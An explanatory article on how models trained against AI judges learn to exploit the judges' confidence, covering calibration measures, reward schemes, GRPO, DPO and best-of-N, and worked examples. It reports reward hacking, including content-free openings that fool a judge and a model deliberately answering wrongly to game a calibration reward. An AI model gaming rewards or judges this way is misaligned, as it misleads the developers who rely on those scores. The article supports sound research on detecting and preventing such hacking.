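# How generators learn to exploit the confidence of AI judges

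## Generators, judges and the confidence that becomes a reward

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further in a phase called post-training. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring every answer by hand would be slow and expensive, so the score often comes from another model, which can also score answers to tasks that have no answer key. However, the trained model can learn to produce whatever the scoring model overrates.

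Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran into this weakness while training a model to answer reasoning questions by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and is rewarded for good ones. The scoring model, the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the new answer and a reference solution, and replied yes if the answer matched the solution and no if it didn't. The reward was 1 for yes and 0 for no. Partway through training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The model being trained had stopped solving the problems and wrote only a generic opening, the kind that normally comes before a solution. The scoring model consistently marked these openings correct, even though it had the reference solution to compare them with.

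The *generator* is the model being trained, which technical papers call the policy. The *judge* is the model that scores its answers. Some judges are general language models that a developer prompts for a verdict, as Zhao and colleagues did. Others are *reward models*, which return a single number for each answer. In the standard method, described in Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers collect people's choices between answers, train a reward model on them, then optimise the generator to score highly on that model. Lambert notes that this score is at best a proxy for the real objective.

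*Reward hacking* means gaining reward without improving the quality that the reward is meant to measure. A judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong outputs it accepts, gives a rough initial idea of how much reward hacking is possible. Zhao and colleagues tested ten content-free replies on the same judge, with questions from many subjects, and it accepted them 51 percent of the time on average.

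Reward hacking can also be much milder than a collapse. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to use goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal gave higher scores to outputs with creature words than to outputs for the same task without them. No single mention was a mistake, but a slight, steady preference was enough to create the habit, which spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI does not say whether a model produced the signal, so the case is a better example of reward hacking in general than of exploiting a judge.

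To detect reward hacking, researchers need a *gold check*, a more trusted test of quality that plays no part in the optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) set out the design that most later work copies. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human opinion and labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from these labels. The researchers then optimised the generator against a small model while tracking the large one's score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same design, with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b as the gold check and smaller Qwen3 models as judges. In both designs the gold model is only partly hidden from the judge, because it supplies the judge's training labels. The judge does not receive the gold model's scores for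 the new outputs that the generator finds during optimisation.

### Reading a judge's confidence

A judge's *confidence* is how strongly it favours its verdict. Developers have several ways to read it, and the readings can disagree.

The most direct reading uses the probabilities from which the judge picks its next token. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, take the moment just before the verdict, add up the probability of every token that spells yes, and divide by the total for yes and no together:

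p(YES) = q(YES) / (q(YES) + q(NO))

If the yes tokens hold a probability of 0.72 and the no tokens 0.08, with the rest on other tokens, p(YES) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. This adds almost no computation to the judging call, but it requires access to the token probabilities, and the commercial interface that Gulati and Wunder examined returns them for only the 20 most likely tokens. A developer who reads only the judge's written answer keeps one bit, so 0.51 and 0.99 both become a yes.

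Even the full probability leaves out some of the judge's internal information about which answers are wrong. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on the judge's activations at the same position, then compared it with p(YES) as a way to choose answers for human review. When only 5 percent of answers could be reviewed, the classifier caught more errors than p(YES) in all six combinations of model and dataset, by a median of 7.4 percentage points. But it needed labelled answers from the same kind of task, and it ranked answers less well when they moved it to another dataset.

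Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that when a judge writes an explanation before scoring, its probability is less spread out over the scores. For GPT-4o scoring single answers on one standard benchmark, the average standard deviation was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge has already committed to one line of reasoning when it gives its verdict, so the token probability no longer reflects the other lines it might have taken.

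A second option is to ask the judge how confident it is. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) had judges write a confidence percentage next to the verdict. This works with any model that returns text and adds only a few tokens. But the percentage is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the token probabilities or to how often the judge has been right.

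Repeating the question avoids both the need for access and the reliance on the judge's own estimate. Tian and colleagues asked the judge the same question ten times with some randomness, took the majority verdict, and used the share of replies that agreed with it as the confidence, so eight out of ten gives 0.8. Each repetition can follow a different explanation, so this method recovers some of the variation that a single reasoned verdict hides. It also takes ten times as much computation, which is a problem in training, where the judge must score every output. Liu and colleagues called the judge only once per output and still used as many machines to host their reasoning judges as to train the generator.

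Running a judge repeatedly on the same answer cannot reveal an error it makes every time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, judging the same answers five times in each format. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of eight settings. But for GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two judges, ratings were less accurate in all four of its settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

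The last reading comes from an *ensemble*, in which several judges score the same output and their disagreement measures uncertainty. Each added judge requires more computation. An ensemble can catch a mistake that only one judge makes, but an output that fools every judge produces agreement and therefore looks safe. Such outputs exist. Zhao and colleagues tested content-free replies, and judges from several developers wrongly accepted them, though at very different rates.

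### Calibration

A judge's confidence is useful as a probability only if it matches how often the judge is right. This match, on a given set of outputs, is called *calibration*. When a well-calibrated judge gives verdicts with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them are right.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the verdicts. With n verdicts in a bin and N in all:

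ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts:

| Average confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The ECE is 0.11. Most of it comes from the top row, where the judge is overconfident. Tian and colleagues also found overconfidence in most of the judges they tested.

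A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a judge's confidence is useful. This judge was right 75 times in 100, so if it had attached a confidence of 0.75 to every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would be useless for telling good verdicts from bad. ECE also averages over all bins, and Tian and colleagues object that this ignores the high-confidence region, where users act on a judge's verdicts without checking them. Much of the reward for a generator in training also lies in that region.

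A judge's calibration also depends on the set of outputs it is judging. The table above holds for the mix of answers that produced it, and that mix shifts when the generator changes its answers.

### How confidence becomes reward

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, but its effect depends on how the developer turns p(YES) into a verdict. If the developer accepts whenever p(YES) exceeds 0.5, an output at 0.3 gets nothing and one at 0.51 gets as much as one at 0.99. If the developer instead samples the verdict from the judge, the output at 0.3 gets a reward 30% of the time. The average reward then equals p(YES), so even an output that the judge will probably reject gets some reward on average.

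Coarse rewards leave many outputs tied, and a tie provides no signal to training methods that compare outputs with one another. Zhang and colleagues found that ratings from 0 to 10 produced fewer ties than true/false verdicts in all eight settings, and the generators trained on ratings scored higher on average in 10 of 16 comparisons. The advantage is modest, but it gives developers a reason to prefer finer rewards.

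A judge's token probabilities offer a finer reward still. If the judge scores answers on a numerical scale, the developer can take the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gives each one:

s = Σ x · p(x)

Here x is a possible score and p(x) is its probability. Wang and colleagues found that this *expected score* agreed better with human preferences than the single most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. According to *TrustJudge* (2025), this is because picking the most likely score maps quite different distributions onto the same number and discards the judge's uncertainty, which the expected score partly keeps. Liu and colleagues used the expected score as a training reward because it distinguishes better between outputs.

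If a judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to a score of 7 and 0.4 to a score of 6, the reward is the expected score, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6. After some training, the judge assigns 0.9 to 7 and 0.1 to 8 for the generator's output, so the reward is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 8 = 7.1. The most likely score is 7 both times, so anyone reading the written verdicts would see no change, yet the reward rose by 0.5. Of that rise, 0.4 came from the judge no longer assigning any probability to a 6, and 0.1 from it assigning some to an 8.

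The judge may have become more confident because the answer improved, or because it gained a feature that the judge overrates. The reward is the same in either case.

A generator earns more reward when the judge's probability shifts towards higher scores. It can cause this shift by making the judge more confident in a good score or by getting it to put a little probability on a better one. Certainty alone does not raise the reward, because a judge split evenly between 5 and 9 gives an expected score of 7.0, the same as a judge certain of a 7.

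Reward models return no distribution, but their scores carry confidence in another form. Developers usually fit them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another depends on the gap between the two scores:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

A score gap of 2 points corresponds to 88 percent confidence, and a gap of 4 points to 98 percent. When training raises the score of the generator's answers by 4 points, the reward model in effect assigns a 98 percent probability that the new answers are better than the old ones.

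### How a score becomes pressure on the generator

A score changes nothing until some procedure acts on it. Three procedures recur in the experiments on judges.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the generator writes a group of outputs, often eight, for each prompt. The judge scores them all, and each output receives an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then makes the tokens of outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far one step can move them. Suppose seven outputs earn 6.6 and the eighth earns 7.1. The eighth gets an advantage of about 2.65 and the others −0.38. If the eighth had earned 6.65, a lead of only 0.05, its advantage would be the same, because the division rescales every group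 to the same spread. A tiny increase in the judge's confidence can therefore affect training as much as a real difference in quality.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that this rescaling, which divides by the standard deviation, does little harm when rewards are 0 or 1. When rewards are averaged over many people's votes, it can, in the worst case, give one person's vote as much weight as all the votes together. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests the effect of the division on a reward model's scores, which are fine-grained and noisy. Dropping the division raised an 8-billion-parameter generator's win rate on one benchmark from 57.0 to 61.2 percent, though the wins were decided by GPT-4o, which is also an AI judge. Of the three GRPO variants that *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares,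 only the original GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a generator on pairs of outputs, in which a person or a judge has marked one as better. Training raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, measured against a frozen copy of the starting generator. This shift in probabilities serves as the reward, so DPO needs no separate reward model. In the standard version the label records only the winner, so a pair in which the judge favoured the winner by 51 to 49 trains the generator in the same way as one in which it was certain. A faulty target is still a problem without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods follow the same kind of curve as reinforcement learning. Quality, as judged by GPT-4 in that work, rises as the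 generator moves away from its starting point and later falls.

Best-of-N puts pressure on the judge through selection alone, without any training. The generator writes N outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, sometimes to use as training data afterwards. If one output in a hundred contains a flaw that leads the judge to overrate it, a batch of 64 has a 47 percent chance of containing at least one such output, and the judge then tends to pick it.

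Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and GRPO's advantages stay the same if every score in a group shrinks by the same factor. Scaling down a uniformly overconfident judge's scores by a constant factor therefore changes nothing under either method. To have an effect, a correction must change the ranking of the outputs or, under GRPO, the relative gaps between their scores.

The most common restraint on this is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained generator has moved from its starting version. It is the average, over the outputs the generator now writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become. For an output whose probability has risen from 0.002 to 0.2, that logarithm is 4.6. In reinforcement learning, the developer subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward. The frozen copy in DPO has a similar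 effect. In best-of-N, the divergence follows from N by the formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

The penalty limits how far the generator moves but doesn't improve the direction it moves in. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the generator had moved, with or without the penalty, and they likened the penalty's effect to stopping the run early. They warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Liu and colleagues also saw no gain from the penalty and left it out of their main runs.

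*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives from an idealised model that the divergence a developer can safely allow in the generator grows only with the logarithm of the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model. Ten times the data therefore supports about 2.3 more units of divergence. The paper's experiments, with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, fit this law closely.

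Divergence is only a rough guide to damage. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a generator's behaviour while adding little divergence. The collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe was easier to spot, because divergence surged as the answers got shorter.

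## How well judges know when they are wrong

Most measurements of judge calibration use a fixed set of answers, with no generator learning from the scores. They show how far a developer could trust a judge's confidence at the start of training, which is usually not very far on hard material.

### Overconfidence on hard comparisons

Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers to questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One answer in each pair is correct and the other contains a subtle error, so a judge can't succeed by preferring the better style.

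When the judges stated their confidence as a percentage, the most accurate, Qwen3-235B-A22B, picked the correct answer 77 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.12. GPT-4o was right 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, with an ECE of 0.39. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20 percent of the time, with an ECE of 0.74. A score that far below chance means that either the judge favored some feature of the wrong answers or the scoring counted other failures as errors, so the most extreme figures deserve some caution.

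Nine of the 14 judges had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) when confidence was measured by asking ten times and counting how often the answers agreed than when they were asked once for a percentage. GPT-4o's ECE rose to 0.47 with repeated asking.

As an alternative to ECE, Tian and colleagues proposed the *TH-Score*. It takes the verdicts with confidence within ε of 100 percent or of 0 percent, where ε is usually 10 points, and combines their accuracy with their share of all verdicts:

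TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in the two bands

The TH-Score is positive if the judge is right more than half the time in these bands, and it grows as more verdicts fall inside them. For GPT-4.1, 38 percent of verdicts fell in the bands and 83.5 percent of those were right, which gives (e^0.335 − 1) × 38 = 15.1. The published figure is half that, 7.55, and the other entries are off by about the same factor. Two of the paper's tables also show different models with the top score, so its TH-Score rankings are shaky.

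The accuracy and coverage figures behind the score are more informative. When ε was 15 points, 74 percent of Llama-3.3-70B's verdicts fell in the high-confidence bands, and only 48 percent of those were right. A developer who kept only those verdicts would have done no better than chance.

Tian and colleagues also proposed a remedy, *LLM-as-a-Fuser*, in which a fuser model reads the verdicts, confidence figures and explanations of a panel of judges, then gives its own verdict and confidence. With Qwen3-235B-A22B as the fuser, accuracy rose from 77 to 86 percent and ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.06. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy improved most, from 20 to 67 percent.

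Much of this gain comes from the panel rather than the fuser. A simple majority vote, which ignores the explanations, was right 80 percent of the time with an ECE of 0.11, and seven of the 12 fusers did worse than that. When Qwen3-235B-A22B overruled the majority, it was right 34 times and wrong 12 times, while GPT-4o was right 6 times and wrong 112 times. GPT-4o was also worse calibrated as a fuser than when it judged alone. So the method works if the developer already knows which model is good at weighing other models' explanations. It also needs a call to every judge on the panel and one to the fuser.

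### Accuracy and calibration come apart

JudgeBench is deliberately hard, and difficulty makes overconfidence worse. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones.

Stronger models are not reliably better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking for each answer and the probability that it was right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that only someone who had been at a particular place could know. The models were answering questions rather than judging answers, so the test is only indirect evidence about judges.

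It uses the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a model gets its best expected score only by stating its true chance of being right. A model that guesses among four options and states 25 percent confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average.

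Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to the one human tester's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guessing baseline. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy, 71 and 69 percent, but scored 0.133 and 0.213. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, had by far the worst score, 0.367. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25 percent or above 80 percent, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right. A developer who chooses a judge by its accuracy or release date therefore learns little about how reliable its confidence is.

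### Intervals with a guarantee

A developer can also attach a margin of error to each score. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that requires no access to the judge's training and no assumption about how its errors are distributed. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) applies the method to several judges at once, on the grounds that the usual measures of confidence are often biased, unstable, overconfident or expensive.

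In the basic version, the developer collects outputs that people have already rated, say 99 of them, and records how far the judge's score was from each human rating. For 90 percent coverage, the developer sorts these errors and takes the 90th smallest. If that error is 0.8, a new output with a score of 3.6 gets the interval from 2.8 to 4.4. The human rating of a new output then falls inside its interval with a probability between 90 and 91 percent.

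Sheng and colleagues compared nine variants, most of which let interval width differ between outputs. When GPT-4o mini rated summaries from 1 to 5, one of the best variants gave intervals 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.62 points wide for coherence, with coverage close to 90 percent for both. The coherence interval takes up about two-thirds of the scale, so this judge's coherence scores separate only very good summaries from very bad ones. On four reasoning datasets of about 200 examples each, the same variant's coverage fell to between 84 and 86 percent, possibly because there were too few rated examples. Rounding each interval's ends to ratings people could give raised coverage in most cases.

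The midpoint of the interval can also replace the judge's score. For fluency, GPT-4o mini's raw scores differed from the human ratings by almost 2 points on average, and the midpoints by about half a point. But the midpoints ranked the summaries hardly any better than the expected score did, with a rank correlation of 0.33 against 0.32. The correction mostly moved the scores to the right level, which is useful to someone reading them but makes little difference to best-of-N.

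Sheng and colleagues suggest that their intervals could help make AI feedback for reinforcement learning more reliable. But the guarantee requires the new outputs to be *exchangeable* with the rated ones, which roughly means that both come from the same source in the same way. The guarantee also holds only on average across all outputs, so ratings for a particular kind of output could fall outside their intervals much more than 10 percent of the time.

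### Corrections that don't travel

If a judge is overconfident on one task, a developer can fit a formula that converts its stated confidence into a more accurate probability. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether such a formula still works on another task.

They used two standard formulas. *Temperature scaling* converts the probability to log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts back. With T = 2, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and one of 0.99 becomes 0.91. *Platt scaling* multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another, so it can also shift all the probabilities up or down.

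Thirteen judges gave the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains that included mathematics, code and summaries. The answers came from two small generators. For each judge, Afrin and Shihab fitted the formulas on 24 answers from one domain and tested them on 24 answers from another, for a total of 1,176 transfers. They also tried fitting the formulas on 16 labelled answers from the test domain. The table shows the main group of 448 transfers, which used eight judges of up to 7 billion parameters.

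| Formula | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | All the other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 answers from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling transferred poorly. In a fifth of the fits its multiplier fell almost to zero, so the formula gave every answer nearly the same probability, the share of correct answers in the old domain. Temperature scaling can't fail this way and transferred fairly well. Afrin and Shihab's abstract compares 9 percent for temperature scaling on new labels with 34 percent for transferred Platt scaling, but that changes both the formula and the labels. Temperature scaling alone gives 9 percent on new labels and 13 percent when transferred,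 a difference well within the study's margin of error.

A transferred correction can do more harm than good for better judges. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had better raw confidence, and transferred Platt scaling made it worse in 55 percent of transfers. Transferred scaling also hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5 on average, but Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels helped it.

Even the successful corrections added little information. Transferred temperature scaling lowered the small judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.267, which is still worse than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50 percent. Before correction, the judges scored a right answer above a wrong one only about 61 percent of the time, and temperature scaling can't improve this because it doesn't change the order of the scores.

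Temperature scaling has no effect on best-of-N. Under GRPO it changes the relative gaps between rewards, but this doesn't always help. With T = 2, for example, raw confidences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.75 and 0.91. The gap between the top two grows from 18 to 39 percent of the total range. GRPO rescales the range anyway, so the correction gives the generator relatively more reward for making an already confident judge more confident.

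Labelling answers in every new domain is expensive, so developers would like a cheaper way to predict when Platt scaling transferred from another domain will do harm. One candidate is the difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers. In the main group, this difference correlated only weakly with the harm (r = 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero), and with the second generator's answers the correlation fell to 0.09.

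An example from the paper shows why the difference can be a misleading warning sign. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.75 and the other half 0.25. In the old domain, 75 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second are correct. In the new domain, these figures are reversed. Half the answers are correct in each domain, so the difference is zero, even though every probability is off by 50 percentage points in the new domain.

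Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled answers from the new domain can't guarantee a good correction. Two domains could look identical to the judge even if 25 percent of the answers are correct in one and 75 percent in the other. Any single probability would then be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

The problem also arises when the task stays the same but the outputs change. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges of harmful content with human labels, using outputs from models and conditions unlike those used to validate the judges. Accuracy was often close to 50 percent on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. This sample was harder than an ordinary mix because it contained only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still contradicted the human labels,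 so their agreement did not guarantee accuracy.

### Rewarding a judge for stating its confidence accurately

A developer could train a judge to state its confidence accurately instead of correcting that confidence afterwards. One possible reward is the Brier score, under which a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can game such a reward by being wrong on purpose.

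Suppose a judge's reward is minus the squared error of its stated confidence, and its best verdict has a 70 percent chance of being right. If it gives that verdict and states 70 percent, its reward is −(0.3)² = −0.09 when right and −(0.7)² = −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. If it deliberately gives a verdict that is certain to be wrong and states 0 percent, its confidence is perfectly accurate and it gets a higher reward of 0.

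Adding a reward of 1 for a correct verdict removes the problem. The honest verdict now earns 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, and the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

The trick needs a reply that is sure to count as wrong. A judge choosing between two verdicts can't get one by reversing an uncertain verdict. If the original verdict is 70 percent likely to be right, the reversed one is still right 30 percent of the time, and stating 30 percent confidence in it earns the same average score of −0.21. But a reply outside the two options would work if the scoring marks it as wrong. Tan and colleagues saw this kind of reply when they trained models to answer questions rather than to judge. One model wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

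To rule out such tricks, they define a *non-hackable* reward scheme. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. The scheme must meet three conditions:

1. As c rises, f(c) rises and g(c) falls.
2. Whatever the true chance p of being right, stating c = p gives the highest average reward.
3. The average reward for an honest answer, c × f(c) + (1 − c) × g(c), rises with c.

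The third condition is that being right more often must earn a higher reward. Squared error alone fails this condition because the honest reward is −c(1 − c), which is lower when c is 50 percent than when it is 0. Adding 1 for a right answer changes the honest reward to c², which always rises with c.

The size of the bonus matters too. If the squared error counts double while the bonus stays at 1, an honest attempt earns c(2c − 1) on average, where c is the model's chance of being right. This is negative when c is below 50 percent. A model that has a 30 percent chance of being right would average −0.12 for an honest attempt and 0 for a deliberate failure.

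Tan and colleagues prove that, once the first two conditions hold, a simpler test is enough for the third, which is that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. With squared error alone, a right answer earns −1 at zero confidence and a wrong one earns 0, so the scheme fails. With the bonus of 1, both earn 0 and it passes. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one meets a weaker version of the definition, because it gives no reason to answer wrongly but also no reason to state confidence accurately.

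Tan and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters. They randomly removed some of the source texts from a reading task, and the table shows the percentage of right answers Qwen 2.5 (3B) gave on it.

| Reward | Hackable | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | No (weaker version) | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Squared error only | Yes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness and double squared error | Yes | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
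| Correctness and squared error | No | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |

With double squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this pattern, since failing deliberately increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. These losses could be hard to notice in training if overall accuracy were still rising.

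The theory describes what a model has an incentive to do, but training doesn't always follow that incentive. The same double-weighted reward drove accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset and barely changed it on another. One non-hackable scheme, which penalises confident errors especially heavily, also cut accuracy on easy questions in the first dataset from 53 to 33 percent, although the model had nothing to gain from wrong answers.

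Calibration improved where training went well. On the second mathematics dataset, the model trained for correctness alone was the most overconfident, while the one trained with both correctness and squared error was well calibrated. To train a judge this way, a developer needs verdicts labeled as correct or incorrect, and Tan and colleagues warn that errors in those labels can carry over into the judge's stated confidence.

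## Why training against a judge breaks its calibration

A judge is calibrated with respect to a particular set of outputs. Training the generator changes its outputs, so the judge can lose its calibration even if the judge stays the same.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) calls this *transport failure* and distinguishes it from the more familiar problem of new prompts, since it can occur even when the prompts stay the same. The generator starts to write different kinds of answers, such as longer ones, and the judge's bias depends on the kind of answer, so a score of 0.8 no longer corresponds to the same quality. A developer can check for this by collecting trusted labels for some of the new outputs and testing whether the old conversion from score to quality is still right on average.

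Reward models have the same problem, because developers usually train them on outputs from the starting generator. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model fitted this way is statistically inconsistent for the trained generator, which means more data from the starting generator wouldn't correct it.

### A worked example

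In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β, the generator that best balances reward against the penalty follows a known formula, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

new share ∝ old share × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". After the multiplication, dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100 percent. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimisation.

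Suppose 30 percent of a generator's answers to a question are correct, and the judge gives them a confidence of 0.60. Another 60 percent are plainly wrong and get 0.05. The last 10 percent are wrong but polished, and they get 0.90. The judge's mean confidence is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.30, which matches the generator's accuracy, so a developer who compares the two averages finds nothing wrong.

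Now the developer uses the judge's confidence as the reward. At β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the share of correct answers by exp(1.2) = 3.3, the share of plainly wrong answers by 1.1 and the share of polished wrong answers by 6.0. The table shows the resulting shares and those for weaker penalties.

| β | Correct | Plainly wrong | Polished but wrong | Mean confidence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
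| Before training | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 44% | 29% | 27% | 52% | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 5% | 57% | 74% | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.1% | 87% | 86% | 1.76 |

A little optimisation helps, because it mostly removes the plainly wrong answers. Once those are nearly gone, further optimisation replaces correct answers with polished wrong ones, which the judge scores higher. Accuracy peaks at about 45 percent, near β = 0.35, but mean confidence rises throughout, so the judge's scores can't be used to tell when accuracy starts to fall. At β = 0.1 the judge is overconfident by 73 percentage points, although it still gives each kind of answer the same confidence as before.

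This doesn't take extreme optimisation. The last row has a divergence of 1.76, slightly less than that of best-of-16.

### Calibration at every confidence level

The judge in this example had an obvious weakness before training. Its average score was right, but every answer it scored at 0.90 was wrong. A careful developer could require the judge to be calibrated at every confidence level, not just on average.

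For a single question, the formula implies that this would be enough, because it multiplies all answers with the same confidence by the same factor and so keeps the mix of right and wrong answers at each confidence level the same. Real training differs from this ideal in important ways.

One difference is that the formula applies to each question separately, while developers measure calibration over many questions. For example, a generator might answer an easy question correctly every time and a hard one incorrectly every time. Suppose the judge gives a score of 0.9 to 90 percent of the answers to the easy question and 10 percent of the answers to the hard one, and a score of 0.1 to the rest. If both questions have the same number of answers, the judge is perfectly calibrated, because 90 percent of the answers scored 0.9 are right and 10 percent of those scored 0.1 are right. After training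 with β = 0.1, nearly all the answers to both questions get 0.9, but only half of them are right.

Training can also amplify flaws that are too rare for a calibration test to reliably detect. Suppose a flaw appears in one answer out of 10,000 and makes the judge fully confident, while its confidence in every other answer is 0.3. A test with 1,000 labelled answers would have a 90 percent chance of including no flawed answers. Even in a test that covered every possible answer, the flaw would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the calibration error. But the formula with β = 0.05 makes the flawed answers about 1.2 million times more common relative to the others, so they make up 99 percent of the output.

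*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes how a developer who recalibrates the judge on labelled samples can miss some of its errors. Samples from the starting generator miss the judge's errors on outputs it rarely produces, and training then concentrates on those outputs. Samples from a generator already trained against the judge include those outputs. But if the judge underrates typical outputs, training drives the generator away from them, so its samples miss that error. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error the judge has needs samples that cover both.

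Finally, training a real generator raises the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by different factors. Its answers all depend on the same parameters, so a superficial habit can spread faster than a difficult skill even when the judge scores them the same.

### Three routes to an undeserved reward

A generator can earn more reward without producing better outputs. This can happen when the judge is confidently wrong, when the scoring rewards outputs that leave the judge unsure, or when a graded score gradually rises while the verdict stays the same.

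The judge is confidently wrong about both the polished wrong answers in the worked example and the content-free openings that Zhao and colleagues found, so they get a high reward however the developer turns confidence into a score. Requiring more confidence can make things worse. If the developer in the example accepted only answers that the judge scored above 0.8, every accepted answer would be wrong.

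When a judge gives partial credit to answers it can't assess, the generator can gain reward by creating doubt. Suppose a generator solves a hard question one time in ten, and the judge gives 0.9 to a right answer and 0.05 to a recognisably wrong one. Honest attempts average 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135. If the judge gives 0.3 to an answer too vague to check, the generator scores more than twice as much by always answering vaguely, even though it never solves the question.

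A judge's uncertainty can also make its scores vary from one call to the next. If this noise is independent between calls and averages zero, a generator that maximises its average reward gains nothing from it. An answer that scores 3 half the time and 7 the other half has the same average reward as one that always scores 5.

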